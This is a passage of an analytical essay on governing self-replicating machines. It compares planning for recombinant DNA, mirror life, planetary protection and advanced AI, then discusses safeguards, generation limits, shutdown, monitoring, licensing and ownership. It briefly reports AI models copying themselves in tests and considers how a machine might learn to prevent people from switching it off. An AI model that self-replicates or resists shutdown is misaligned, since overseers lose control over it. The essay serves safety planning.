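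Time and public debate are harder to measure than grants, so these figures can't rule out the kind of distraction that Drexler and Nordmann complained about. Some scientists and officials must have spent hours answering questions about grey goo that they could have spent on carbon nanotubes. In Washington, however, attention mostly shifted from replicators to nanoparticles. Congress requested a study of several subjects, including replicators, and the chapter it received was about nanoparticles.

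### Whether the planners discredited their own subject

The subject lost respectability. Hall linked some of the concerns to science fiction, Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children, and Congress replaced "molecular manufacturing" with a less controversial term. The National Research Council's list of related reading for its workshop included Joy's essay and *Prey*, Michael Crichton's 2002 novel about a deadly swarm of tiny machines, alongside the technical papers.

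It is less clear that the planning caused this. Joy and Crichton reached far more readers than the Foresight Guidelines, which are mostly dry advice about design and legal liability. The lack of experiments would have hurt the subject's standing even if Drexler had never mentioned grey goo. The National Research Council said it had difficulty judging his ideas because many of the key concepts had not been demonstrated.

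Researchers and companies also had an interest in not being associated with molecular replicators. Supporters of the House bill expected a trillion-dollar market in just over a decade, and Hall warned that public fears had already damaged nuclear power and genetically modified food. A chemist applying for a grant to make better coatings would not want reviewers to connect the work with runaway robots.

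Still, the planners could have done more to protect their credibility. *Engines of Creation* vividly presented the most alarming possibility, and only later did Drexler stress that factories wouldn't need free-living replicators. The people who wrote the rules also relied too much on one another's approval. An endorsement from a few chemists who doubted the machines would ever work but thought the precautions sensible would have been more convincing than Zyvex's.

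## How early planning went for other technologies

Unlike the nanotechnology planners, the biologists who worried about recombinant DNA in the 1970s had experiments of their own that they could stop. People calling for early planning of newer technologies still cite them. Three other efforts are worth comparing with theirs: preventing mirror life (cells built from mirror-image molecules), keeping spacecraft from contaminating other worlds, and controlling advanced AI. For each effort, it helps to know how much lead time the planners had, who they were, what they decided, whom the decision bound, and whether it held.

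### Recombinant DNA

By 1973, researchers in California had joined DNA from different organisms and shown that bacteria would copy the combined DNA. One fear this raised, Lewis writes in *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*, was that genes from a cancer-causing virus might multiply inside bacteria living in the human gut. Nobody had fallen ill, and Sundaram (2023) notes in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that nobody had even performed a potentially dangerous experiment.

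In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg, whose laboratory had done some of the first work on recombinant DNA, joined colleagues in asking scientists to "voluntarily defer" certain experiments until an international meeting could discuss them. As far as anyone knows, all of them complied. The pause lasted about seven months, until the meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The technique already existed, so the planners had almost no lead time before its invention, but its riskiest uses still lay ahead.

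The participants agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Their statement became the basis for the guidelines the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to sealed cabinets behind airlocks. They also required biological containment, the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. One strain needed nutrients it was unlikely to find in the human gut, an early example of vitamin dependence.

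For riskier experiments, the NIH wanted strains in which no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, so pouring one down the drain could leave 10,000 survivors even if the strain met the standard. If the laboratory also kept 99.99% of the bacteria from escaping, the expected number would fall to one. Biological and physical containment therefore worked best together, without either having to be perfect.

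The NIH relaxed the rules as evidence came in. In the late 1970s, researchers tested one of the feared cases in a maximum-security laboratory by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into gut bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus. Lewis says people could eventually do many of the regulated experiments on an open bench, or even in a basement, and that in 34 years nobody had documented any harm to public health from the technology.

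The guidelines bound researchers with NIH funding, who included most American academics in the field. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and the NIH took away some of his grants. Companies were free to ignore the guidelines, although most said they would follow them. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed binding ordinances. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) partly credits the ordinances for the city's later success in biotechnology, because the company Biogen wanted clear and stable rules. Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT, so the industry might have grown there anyway, but the rules evidently didn't drive it away.

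Critics complain that the scientists defined the problem too narrowly. Sundaram counts about 150 molecular biologists at Asilomar, along with a few journalists, a handful of non-practising lawyers and one bioethicist. The agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. Sundaram quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who objected that the organizers had treated the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means."

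Lewis thinks the organizers were right to do so. If they had invited everyone and discussed everything, he argues, they would never have settled the safety question, and biotechnology might have been "stillborn". But he wonders whether parallel public discussions could have softened the later fights over genetically modified food, cloning and patents. Separating the technical safety discussions from the public ones seems sensible for self-replicating machines too, because the engineers who know how to stop a factory from copying itself have no special knowledge of who should own the copies.

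Asilomar is weaker evidence for early planning than its reputation suggests, because the danger turned out to be very small. It shows that scientists can agree on precautions quickly and loosen them later, but not whether those precautions would have prevented a catastrophe had the danger been greater.

### Mirror life

The closest current parallel to a self-replicating machine is the mirror bacterium, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Life uses "right-handed" building blocks for DNA and "left-handed" ones for proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. It could not evolve from existing life, because every molecule would have to flip at once, so it will exist only if someone builds it.

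A 1992 letter to the journal *Science*, quoted in the workshop slides *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), warned that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. For the next 27 years, people who wanted to prevent mirror life had very little to rely on besides this published warning. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that as late as 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells. Chinese and European funders also supported related work.

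In December 2024, 38 scientists made another attempt at early planning with *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), also published in *Science*. Some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. They thought the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least a decade away. They had also written a technical report of about 300 pages, which sceptics could check.

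Adamala and colleagues argued that mirror bacteria might find enough food to grow. They could not digest many ordinary nutrients, but some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on those alone. Bacteria regularly leak into the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system usually clears them. It recognizes them largely by molecular shape, so it might respond too weakly to mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until they killed the host. Outside the body, the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to digest them. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

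They also considered making mirror bacteria dependent on an ingredient that nature doesn't supply. They rejected this partly because the bacteria might evolve a way round it, and partly because anyone who obtained the bacteria would find it "comparatively straightforward" to remove the safeguard. Designers of self-replicating machines should take the second objection seriously, because this kind of dependence protects people much better against an accident than against a thief with a good laboratory.

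The benefits of mirror bacteria looked small by comparison. Drugs made from mirror molecules can last longer, but chemists can produce these molecules without living cells. The group therefore recommended that nobody do research aimed at creating mirror organisms, that funders not fund it, and that governments consider monitoring sales of some of the ingredients. It wanted no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules.

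Some of the planning for mirror life happened quickly. Ireland writes that several American funders have said they won't support attempts to create it. In June 2025, experts at a conference held by the Institut Pasteur in Paris concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. At a meeting at Asilomar marking the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference, participants signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. This statement needed less agreement than the 1975 statement, because the organizers published all 27 proposals that at least 10% of participants endorsed.

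By early 2026 no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium on research to create mirror organisms, and some experts doubted that the evidence justified one. Gillum and colleagues polled about 125 people at a Washington workshop, many of whom worked in biosafety or government oversight. When asked whether to prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, 27% said yes, 31% said no and 42% were unsure. Yet 80% thought governments should already be considering regulation. The group was small and self-selected, but its members would have to apply any rules.

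The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarizes another workshop, where one participant called it premature to identify measures for reducing the risk and another said that significant evidence was missing. One expert in Cara (2026), *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, took the threat "not at all" seriously because nobody had come close to making a mirror organism. That doesn't settle when to start planning. Adamala and colleagues agree that nobody is close, and consider this the best time to act.

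Researchers could settle some of the disagreement without building anything dangerous. Ireland quotes the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who wants laboratories to check whether immune systems fail to detect mirror molecules. The Institut Pasteur suggests putting ordinary bacteria into a mirror-image environment, which should show how mirror bacteria would fare in ours. One of its biologists, David Bikard, thinks our environment might be toxic to mirror bacteria.

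A harder disagreement is about when to intervene. Gillum and colleagues favour "evidence gates", scientific milestones at which regulators would stop and reassess. One proposed milestone is a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that adapting along the way offers little protection, because there are few reliable warning signs and the first successful experiment might already be impossible to contain. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, a RAND scientist adds that people who want to cause a catastrophe can't yet do the expensive groundwork themselves, so legitimate laboratories should stop well short of completing it.

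The high cost of creating mirror life supports that argument for now. Estimates cited on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, range from $500 million to $1 billion from today's starting point, which few groups could afford. But if the cost halved every three years, a $1 billion project would cost about $31 million after 15 years, and many more groups could afford it.

Detecting mirror life might also help, and Nield (2026) reported in November, in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, that scientists may now have a way to do it. Adamala and colleagues doubt that anyone could do much after finding it in the wild, because nobody could spread mirror antibiotics or mirror viruses through every ecosystem.

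The campaign against mirror life relies heavily on one organization, a weakness it shares with the Foresight Institute's work on nanotechnology. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that members of the 2024 group helped set up, co-organized the Paris conference, requested the National Academies workshop and supported the one in Washington. The conclusions of the three meetings are therefore not independent of one another. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, notes that much of the recent alarm has come from philanthropies concerned with existential risk. Still, the fund has paid for meetings where people disagreed with it, and its allies include scientists who gave up their own projects.

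Lewis predicted in 2009 that serious discussion of a technology would have to wait until people agreed it was very likely to arrive soon. Mirror life is a counterexample, because serious discussion of it began when experts estimated it was still 10 to 30 years away. No one yet knows whether the restraint on developing it will last that long.

### Planetary protection

In 1958, the year after Sputnik, an international scientific council set up a committee on protecting other worlds from contamination. The work soon passed to COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research. The planners had about one year before a Soviet probe hit the Moon in 1959, and 13 years before anything from Earth reached the surface of Mars in 1971.

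Scientists who wanted to keep Earth microbes off Mars were mainly protecting their own research, since a microbe growing there could ruin the search for Martian life. In 1964 the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) adopted a limit of about a one-in-1,000 chance that all the missions of the exploration period together would contaminate Mars. If 100 landings shared that risk equally, each could have about a one-in-100,000 chance of contaminating the planet.

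Planners could set a similar budget for self-replicating machines, but they would struggle to show that anyone was keeping to it. If 1,000 factories shared a one-in-1,000 risk of escape, each would be allowed a risk of one in a million. To be 95% confident from observation alone that factories met that limit, engineers would have to watch about 3 million factories without seeing an escape.

COSPAR had similar trouble, because nobody knew how likely a microbe was to grow on Mars. In the 1980s it largely replaced the probabilities with requirements that engineers could check. An ordinary Mars lander, for example, may carry no more than 300,000 heat-resistant bacterial spores on its surfaces. The spore count is a rough substitute for the chance of contaminating Mars, but a technician can measure it with a swab and a culture dish.

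The 1967 Outer Space Treaty gave the effort a legal basis. Article IX requires states to avoid the "harmful contamination" of other worlds, and Article VI makes them responsible for what their companies do in space. COSPAR's detailed limits are not in the treaty, so they constrain a mission only if its government or space agency applies them.

NASA took the rules seriously for its Viking landers, which it baked for about a day before sending them to Mars in 1975. But it has relaxed precautions when they interfered with missions. In the early 1960s, it stopped heat-sterilizing its lunar probes after engineers suspected that the heat had damaged the electronics of several that failed. In 2011, engineers preparing the Curiosity rover opened a sterile box of drill bits without first clearing the change with the agency's planetary protection officer. NASA responded by moving the mission into a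 less strict category and keeping the rover away from ice.

Private missions have exposed a larger gap in oversight. In 2019 a lander built by the Israeli non-profit SpaceIL crashed on the Moon with several thousand dried tardigrades aboard, tiny animals that can survive extreme conditions. The foundation that supplied the lander's digital archive had added them without telling SpaceIL. The United States had licensed the launch, but its officials did not know about the tardigrades either. The rules for the Moon required little more than paperwork. The tardigrades almost certainly did no harm, because nothing can grow on the lunar surface. But an inspector would find it much harder to detect a few extra lines of code in a lunar factory than undeclared animals on a lander.

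In 2018 the US National Academies found that no American agency clearly had authority to supervise private missions between launch and re-entry. A company that wants to settle Mars can't keep to the present limit of 300,000 spores, because one astronaut carries tens of trillions of microbes. Governments will have to change the rule, confine the settlers to certain areas or refuse to let them go.

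### Advanced AI

In January 2017 AI researchers held their own meeting at Asilomar. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, then published the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. At least 90% of the participants had supported each one. Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity.

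Few agreements by researchers address self-replication so directly, and Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, were among those who signed the principles. But Principle 22 doesn't define "strict" or specify who should check or what should happen to anyone who ignores it. Nearly eight years later, when the Fudan group reported AI models copying themselves in tests, nobody could have used the principle to decide whether the group's precautions were good enough.

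Seven AI companies later made more specific promises. In July 2023 they agreed with the White House to test their models for several dangers, including the ability to self-replicate. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies that had joined by then on what they had disclosed. On average, the companies earned only about half the available marks. Some may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders can't rely on work they don't know about.

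Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made one of the strongest promises. A policy it published in September 2023 committed it to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument may be correct, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it had less to lose by pausing. No outsider had the power to hold the company to its original promise.

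A California statute signed in 2025 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They can still drop promises from the framework, but they must publish and explain the change.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Lead time | Who planned | What they decided | Whom it bound | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Almost none | Molecular biologists, then the NIH | A pause, then containment matched to risk | Researchers with NIH grants, and laboratories in some cities | Yes, until the NIH relaxed it |
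| Mirror life | 10 to 30 years, by experts' estimates | Biologists, some of whom had wanted to build it | Nobody should create mirror organisms | Applicants to some funders | So far, but nobody could build one yet |
| Planetary protection | 1 year for the Moon, 13 for Mars | Space scientists, through COSPAR | Limits on contamination | States by treaty, and companies only through their governments | Mostly for space agencies, less well for private missions |
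| Advanced AI | Nearly 8 years from Principle 22 to the Fudan tests | AI researchers and companies | Strict controls on self-replicating systems, then company promises | Nobody at first, and some developers under recent laws | Partly |
| Molecular nanotechnology | 40 years so far | The Foresight Institute, with some interest from Congress | Guidelines for safe design | Nobody | Untested |

More time to plan did not produce better results. The biologists had the least time and got the clearest outcome, while the nanotechnology planners still don't know after four decades whether their rules work. Four other conditions seem to have mattered more: few actors, a definite hazard, control over funding, and little to lose by holding back.

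These are only suggestions, because four chosen cases can't establish a rule. A condition that is present in half of all cases and has nothing to do with success would still match the outcomes of four cases perfectly one time in 16. Anyone who considered 20 such conditions would expect at least one to fit by luck. These cases are also unusually famous, and the outcome of the mirror life campaign isn't known yet. A fair test would include technologies that people planned for and then forgot, and technologies that turned out well without planning.

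Having few actors helps because, as Joy warned, each additional group might stop cooperating. But this was not enough in AI, where only a handful of companies train the most capable models and each worries about falling behind the others.

When a hazard is specific, people know what to refuse to do. Berg's letter named types of experiment, and the mirror life group named an organism and two of the components needed to build it. Principle 22 named a type of system but left readers to decide what to do about it. People have to be able to recognize the hazard, but it doesn't have to be real, as the case of recombinant DNA shows.

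Research funders could enforce rules by withholding money, so the NIH could punish Cline without a new law. Funders may have similar power over mirror life research while it remains expensive and unprofitable. They have much less power over AI companies, which get their money from investors and customers.

How much people have to give up may be the most important of the four. A seven-month pause delayed some biologists' papers, and giving up mirror bacteria deprives hardly anyone of a product or a job. Biosafety Now, a newsletter critical of risky virus research, complains that some 300 people at the 2025 Asilomar meeting could agree about mirror life but not about experiments on dangerous pathogens, which laboratories already perform. This difference suggests that agreement on mirror life was possible because people find it easier to renounce something they aren't doing.

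Giving up a technology alone is harder partly because rivals might gain from developing it. Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects other countries of doing so. This is the opposite of Anthropic's conclusion about pausing AI, and both positions could be right. A country gains almost nothing by being the first to create an organism that might kill its own citizens and crops, whereas a company that leads in AI can sell it. Someone deciding whether to give up a self-replicating machine alone should therefore ask what a country or company would lose by being the second to build one.

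Different kinds of self-replicating machines would meet different conditions. Free-living molecular replicators look most like mirror life, because the hazard is easy to describe, society would lose little by giving them up, and few groups could now attempt to build one. The comparison is imperfect, since a country that gave up the whole field might be unable to build defences.

Researchers who want to make machines evolve are in much the same position as the biologists of 1974. They are few, work mostly in universities, and get much of their funding from public agencies. A funder could require them to confine evolving hardware to a sealed laboratory, much as the NIH required secure rooms for risky DNA experiments. They would lose some convenience but could continue their research.

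Large self-replicating factories meet fewer of the conditions. It helps that only a few organizations could put one on the Moon. But only certain designs are dangerous, which makes the hazard harder to define, and funders have little leverage over SpaceX because it doesn't need research grants. Governments have some influence as customers and through launch licences, though regulators may learn little about the cargo when they license a launch, as happened with the tardigrades. Restraint would still cost companies little, because none of them yet earns anything from such a factory. A promise to keep importing the microchips would cost SpaceX nothing today, but it could cost billions of dollars a year once the supply of chips was the only limit on the factory's growth.

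## What a plan would contain

Even if a company promised to keep importing microchips for its self-replicating factories, someone would still have to check the cargo, decide how many factories the company may have, and know what to do if one kept copying itself after an order to stop. A useful plan would settle such matters in advance, starting with what engineers still don't know.

### The questions NASA's team left open

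The 1980 study ended with an appendix, *Issues And Concepts For Further Consideration*, listing questions the team had no time to explore. The appendix has 21 entries under four headings: definitions, evolutionary development, cost effectiveness, and people and machines. The table regroups the entries that matter most for planning.

| Subject | Question in the appendix | Position at the end of 2026 |
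|---|---|---|
| Definition | What exactly counts as self-replication? | Still disputed |
| Parts | Could a factory consist of about two dozen kinds of building block? | Possible on paper, but nobody makes such blocks from raw materials |
| Closure | Is less than full closure acceptable? | Yes, for many uses |
| Closure | How small could a self-sufficient machine economy be? | Unknown |
| Software | Can computers write their own assembly software? | Largely yes for single robot tasks, but not for a whole factory |
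| Evolution | Could machines evolve by natural selection? | Yes in software, but nobody has shown it in factory machines |
| Sabotage | Could a hostile program make a machine work for someone else? | Yes, as computer worms have shown |
| Cost | Is an automated lunar factory cheaper than one with a human crew? | Unknown |
| People | Could machines become too complex for people to understand? | Already a problem with large AI models |

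*Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) describes a purely mechanical system made of standard blocks. Most of its machines would fill a space of about 120 blocks. Every extra type of block requires more recycling machines and a larger sorter, so a design with half as many types would need roughly half as many blocks in total. A short list of standard parts would also help inspectors check deliveries.

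Most of the progress has been in software. The appendix contains no questions about ownership, licensing or emergency shutdown, which the team raised elsewhere in its report but did not settle.

### Safeguards in the design

The Foresight Guidelines, which Drexler's circle drafted after its 1999 workshop, are still a good starting point for the design. Freitas and Merkle reproduce them. The firmest rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Evolution within a manufacturing system is only "discouraged". Copied information should be free of errors, and every replicator should be traceable. Under the Guidelines, anyone could buy the products unless they threatened global security, but only developers who accepted the Guidelines should have the machines that make them.

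One proposed safeguard is a broadcast architecture, which lets an operator stop or correct every machine from a single transmitter. But anyone who seizes or imitates the transmitter can control all the machines by sending them false instructions. The safeguard also fails if a machine can store the instructions it receives, which is easy with a modern memory card.

A factory that had to make its own memory would find this much harder. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) proposes magnetic core memory, which stores each bit in a small magnetic ring and flew on the Apollo missions. At 1960s densities, a cubic metre holds about a million bits, so NASA's 272-billion-bit description would fill more than 100 Olympic swimming pools, too large for an inspector to miss. That size is also a problem for Ellery's proposal, because the machine is supposed to carry its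 own instructions. It would need a far shorter description or much denser memory.

Vitamin dependence restricts a machine's supplies instead of its information. The Guidelines suggest making the machine need a fuel or ingredient that doesn't exist in nature, so that it can't find more if it escapes. For a factory on the Moon, where sodium and chlorine are scarce, Ellery and Eiben's *To Evolve or Not to Evolve* (2019) proposes ordinary salt as the controlled ingredient. Without it, the factory could not make silicone or some of the magnets for its motors. A central depot on the Moon itself would provide a second control by managing supplies of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from meteorites.

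Ellery and Eiben point out that central depots would become bottlenecks as the factories multiplied, and that withholding salt would not work on Mars. Anyone can buy salt on Earth, so withholding it on the Moon works only while everyone who can land cargo there refuses to deliver it. The factories would also recycle some of their salt, so an existing one might keep running after deliveries stopped, or share its stock with a copy.

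Encryption can hide a blueprint from thieves, but the Guidelines also recommend it to keep the machines from evolving. A small copying error in unencrypted instructions might produce a slightly different machine that still works. Encryption is meant to make any such error turn the blueprint into nonsense, so that the offspring can't work. Designers would have to choose the cipher carefully, because with some ciphers one wrong bit is still only one wrong bit after decoding. A machine that reads its own blueprint must also hold the key, so a thief who takes the machine gets both. Encryption also doesn't prevent accurate copying.

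Ellery and Eiben would repair errors by adding redundant bits that let a machine reconstruct the original instructions. They report that space systems routinely achieve one error per billion bits, and they would like one per million billion. At the first rate, every copy of NASA's description would contain about 270 errors. At the second, one copy in 3,700 would contain an error, so a million copies would include about 270 flawed ones. A machine could combine the methods by repairing what it can and not building if a final check fails.

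Expiry dates are useful against machines that their owners have abandoned, but they have to apply to the whole lineage. Suppose a factory copies itself once a year and expires after five years. If every copy gets its own five years, the population will still grow by about 97% a year. A fixed calendar date, passed on unchanged, would stop all the descendants at once, including any that people had come to depend on. Either kind of expiry could fail if a machine's clock broke.

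An audit trail records each machine's parent and history. This makes faults easier to trace, though it doesn't prevent them or stop them from spreading. Suppose one seed has become 1,024 factories after ten doublings, and engineers find a fault that began in one of the eight factories that existed after the third doubling. The records would narrow the search to 128 factories. Operators should keep a second set of records elsewhere, since a faulty machine may pass on a false one.

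Ellery and Eiben recommend several layers of protection and compare them with the Royal Navy's layered air defences. If three safeguards fail independently, each once in 1,000 times, all three will fail together only once in a billion times. But if one bad software update could disable all three, and the chance of such an update were one in 10,000, the chance of all three failing together would be at least one in 10,000.

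### A limit on generations

Since at least 1980, designers have considered replicators that stop after a certain number of copies. NASA's team suggested a command that would end copying after a set number of generations. Ellery's more recent version is a physical counter modelled on telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes. Telomeres shorten when a cell divides, and most human cells stop after about 50 divisions.

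Ellery's design attaches a row of blank memory cells to the machine's instructions. The machine physically removes one cell before it copies itself, and the copy gets the shortened row. When no blank cells are left, neither machine can reproduce. Removing a piece of hardware is harder to undo than changing a number in software.

If each machine makes *r* copies in every generation, the population after *i* generations is

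P = (1 + r)^i

If each machine makes two copies per generation, 13 generations produce about 1.6 million machines. If someone fits one extra blank cell by mistake, the limit rises to 4.8 million.

A machine that makes two copies per generation also needs a second counter to stop it from starting a third copy. Ellery compares a failure of this counter to cancer, in which cells escape the normal limits on division. If one machine lost both counters but kept making two copies per generation, and its descendants inherited the fault, they would number 1.6 million after another 13 generations.

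The second counter may not be worth the risk. If a machine has to build its two copies one after the other, and the next generation waits for both, 13 generations take as long as 26 builds. Machines that make one copy per generation would reach a similar population in the time of 20 or 21 builds, without a second counter.

As a final defence, Ellery would store a computer virus in each machine that activates if the machine begins a third copy. The virus would overwrite the settings of the neural networks that control the machine, making them useless for anything else. But the virus would also have to survive copying, and people might not notice it was missing until they needed it.

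Ellery said in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* that he wasn't convinced a runaway population was realistic, but he wanted to show that engineers were working on the problem before building the machines. That is a good reason to publish the design, but someone still has to test the counter over many generations.

### Control of a whole field of factories

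In *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (1982), von Tiesenhausen, a NASA engineer who had worked on the lunar factory study, divides control into levels because a safeguard inside one factory can't determine how many factories there should be. Level I is a single factory, Level II is a field of identical factories, and Level III combines fields that make different products or parts.

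Every level has an automatic system that compares the machinery's condition with a stored model and corrects any differences. A second system responds to outside events with prepared programs. A third, intelligent system handles unforeseen situations, but it exists only at the highest level and can't interfere with the automatic system. The Level II controls stop growth when the field reaches its planned capacity and reprogram any factory whose instructions have changed.

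The original seed carries the plan for the entire field but gives its copies only the programs they need for their own work, so an ordinary copy couldn't start a new field by itself. This also makes the seed a target, because anyone who captured it would have the supervisory programs. Von Tiesenhausen left open where people should be able to intervene.

NASA's team concluded that a machine could learn to prevent people from switching it off only if it could at least form new concepts, inspect itself, write programs, and rebuild or rewire itself. AI can now write programs, and a factory that repairs itself needs some ability to inspect and rebuild itself. Designers could still keep the repair robots away from the shutdown circuits and have people service those circuits instead.

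Researchers who want machines to evolve need a different arrangement. Ellery and Eiben describe EvoSphere, a proposed system in which robot designs can combine and vary but only one production centre can build the robots. Closing the centre would stop evolution, although robots already built would keep running. Ellery and Eiben doubt that anyone can safely steer evolution, and warn that partial control may be worse than none because it creates an illusion of control.

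### Who would license, inspect and respond

The Guidelines rely heavily on self-regulation. Developers who certified that they complied would get cheaper insurance, and those who refused would have less access to technology and markets. Engineers can write and revise such rules quickly, but insurers would struggle to price a risk with no history of claims. The Guidelines also propose legal liability, criminal penalties for misuse, and regulators with clear but limited powers.

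National law can force a company to admit inspectors. A 2016 study for the European Parliament urged strict external control of self-replicating machines, meaning the company making them should not be the only one able to judge or stop them. But a company can move to a country with weaker rules. A treaty could close that gap and let countries inspect one another's factories, but it would take much longer to negotiate and change than a national law.

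These approaches would work best together. Engineers could write the technical standards, national agencies could enforce them, and a treaty could settle who may act if a machine crosses a border or its owner can't stop it.

Licences for replicators would also have to differ from ordinary ones, because approving one machine could mean approving a million. A licence should state the maximum number of copies, and before building each copy, the owner should deposit enough money to dismantle it. Licensing should cover parts and software that would enable a non-replicating machine to copy itself. NASA's team suggested that companies might sell "mule" factories that could make goods but not copies of themselves, and expected a black market in "bootstrap kits" to restore the missing ability.

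The agency that orders a shutdown needs a way to carry it out. NASA's team thought this would be fairly easy for large factories, because a remote signal could cut off their central power supply. It was more worried about machines weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes, which might become too numerous to control. It suggested, among other things, using predator machines to dismantle them, though people would then have to control the predators.

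### Monitoring without a central authority

An inspectorate with access to every workshop could abuse its power. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann consider two alternatives in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017). Citizens could watch the authorities as closely as the authorities watch them, but then nobody would have much privacy. The three writers prefer a network of automatic monitors that reveal information to people only when something crosses a tripwire everyone agreed on beforehand.

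One possible model is ThinThread, an American surveillance programme that encrypted information about individuals until a judge found good reason to investigate them. The government cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001. In a lunar version, monitors could keep a company's manufacturing methods secret but raise an alarm if they counted more factories than its licence allowed.

Peterson and colleagues would eventually let such a network act against dangerous molecular machines. They want its designs open to public inspection, and they want all participating countries to deploy it at the same time. This would require much more secure computers. They think that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but that replacing existing systems all at once is too expensive. They suggest introducing secure systems gradually, much as building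 codes require owners to strengthen old buildings against earthquakes when they renovate.

The network would be decentralized in design but would still have what Peterson and colleagues call "an effective monopoly of force." Somebody would have to decide who could change the tripwires and how to correct a false alarm before the network destroyed a legitimate factory.

Replicators would also make poor monitors of one another. NASA's team pointed out that if machines could evolve, those that repaired their own kind and dismantled others might become more common. They might also evolve false signals of kinship. Monitors should therefore be machines that can't copy themselves, and should come from several manufacturers.

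### Who would own the copies

Ownership could become complicated within a few generations. NASA's team imagined a country leasing a replicator that then made copies from local soil. The owner might ask for the copies back, or let the borrower keep them and charge a royalty. If each factory paid 10% of its revenue to the owner of its parent, then 10% of what remained to the owner of its grandparent, and so on, a factory ten generations from the seed would keep only 35%. Paying one royalty to the seed's owner would be simpler but would concentrate the income.

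Income from self-replicating factories could be enormous. NASA's team imagined a seed factory that grew a thousandfold over 20 years without selling anything. If each seed-sized part of the resulting factory then made goods worth only 1% of the seed's cost per year, the factory could repay the original investment, with 10% annual interest for the 20 years, in about eight months. But the team warned that a flood of products would lower prices and profits, so the calculation might not hold if many investors acted on it.

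When a company doubles its output, it often hires more people, who receive part of the gain as wages. Replicators could double output with hardly any new workers. In jobs that machines did equally well, employers would have little reason to pay people more than the machines cost. Wages might fall less where customers preferred a person or the law required one.

Falling prices for manufactured goods would help people, but not with buying land, which machines can't copy. If a worker's pay fell by half, the price of manufactured goods fell by 90%, and land prices stayed the same, the worker could buy five times as many goods but only half as much land.

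In housing, for example, the gains might go to landowners. Suppose a house costs $300,000, including $100,000 for the land. If replicators cut construction costs by 90%, the house will cost $120,000, and land will account for most of the price. Buyers might then spend their savings bidding against one another for better locations. Owners of ore deposits or good solar sites could gain in the same way.

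Peterson and colleagues propose giving people tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. If advanced AI made human labour nearly worthless but investments extremely profitable, these rights would give everyone something to invest. They would be distributed gradually, which might discourage people from selling everything immediately, a concern because many Russians sold their privatization vouchers cheaply in the early 1990s. A plan would still need to provide for people born after the distribution.

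Governments could also charge for the use of land and minerals and pay everyone a regular dividend, as Alaska does with some of its oil wealth. Unlike a single distribution, this would keep people from selling a lifetime's share for quick cash, and the charge would fall on resources that replicators can't multiply. The charge would be easier to introduce before a few owners had acquired the best sites.

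### What space law leaves open

Any plan to distribute rights in space would have to deal with the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Article II prohibits countries from appropriating the Moon through sovereignty claims, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means." Countries still disagree about whether this bars mining. The United States lets its citizens own the resources they extract, and the Artemis Accords, which many countries have signed, state that extraction is not inherently appropriation. A government that issued titles to unmined ground would have a much weaker legal case.

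The Treaty sets no size at which use becomes appropriation. One of NASA's designs put each seed under a dome 120 metres across. One dome looks like a research station, but after ten doublings the domes would cover more than 11 square kilometres. If they occupied the best deposits or the sunniest ridges, other countries could complain of appropriation even if nobody had claimed sovereignty.

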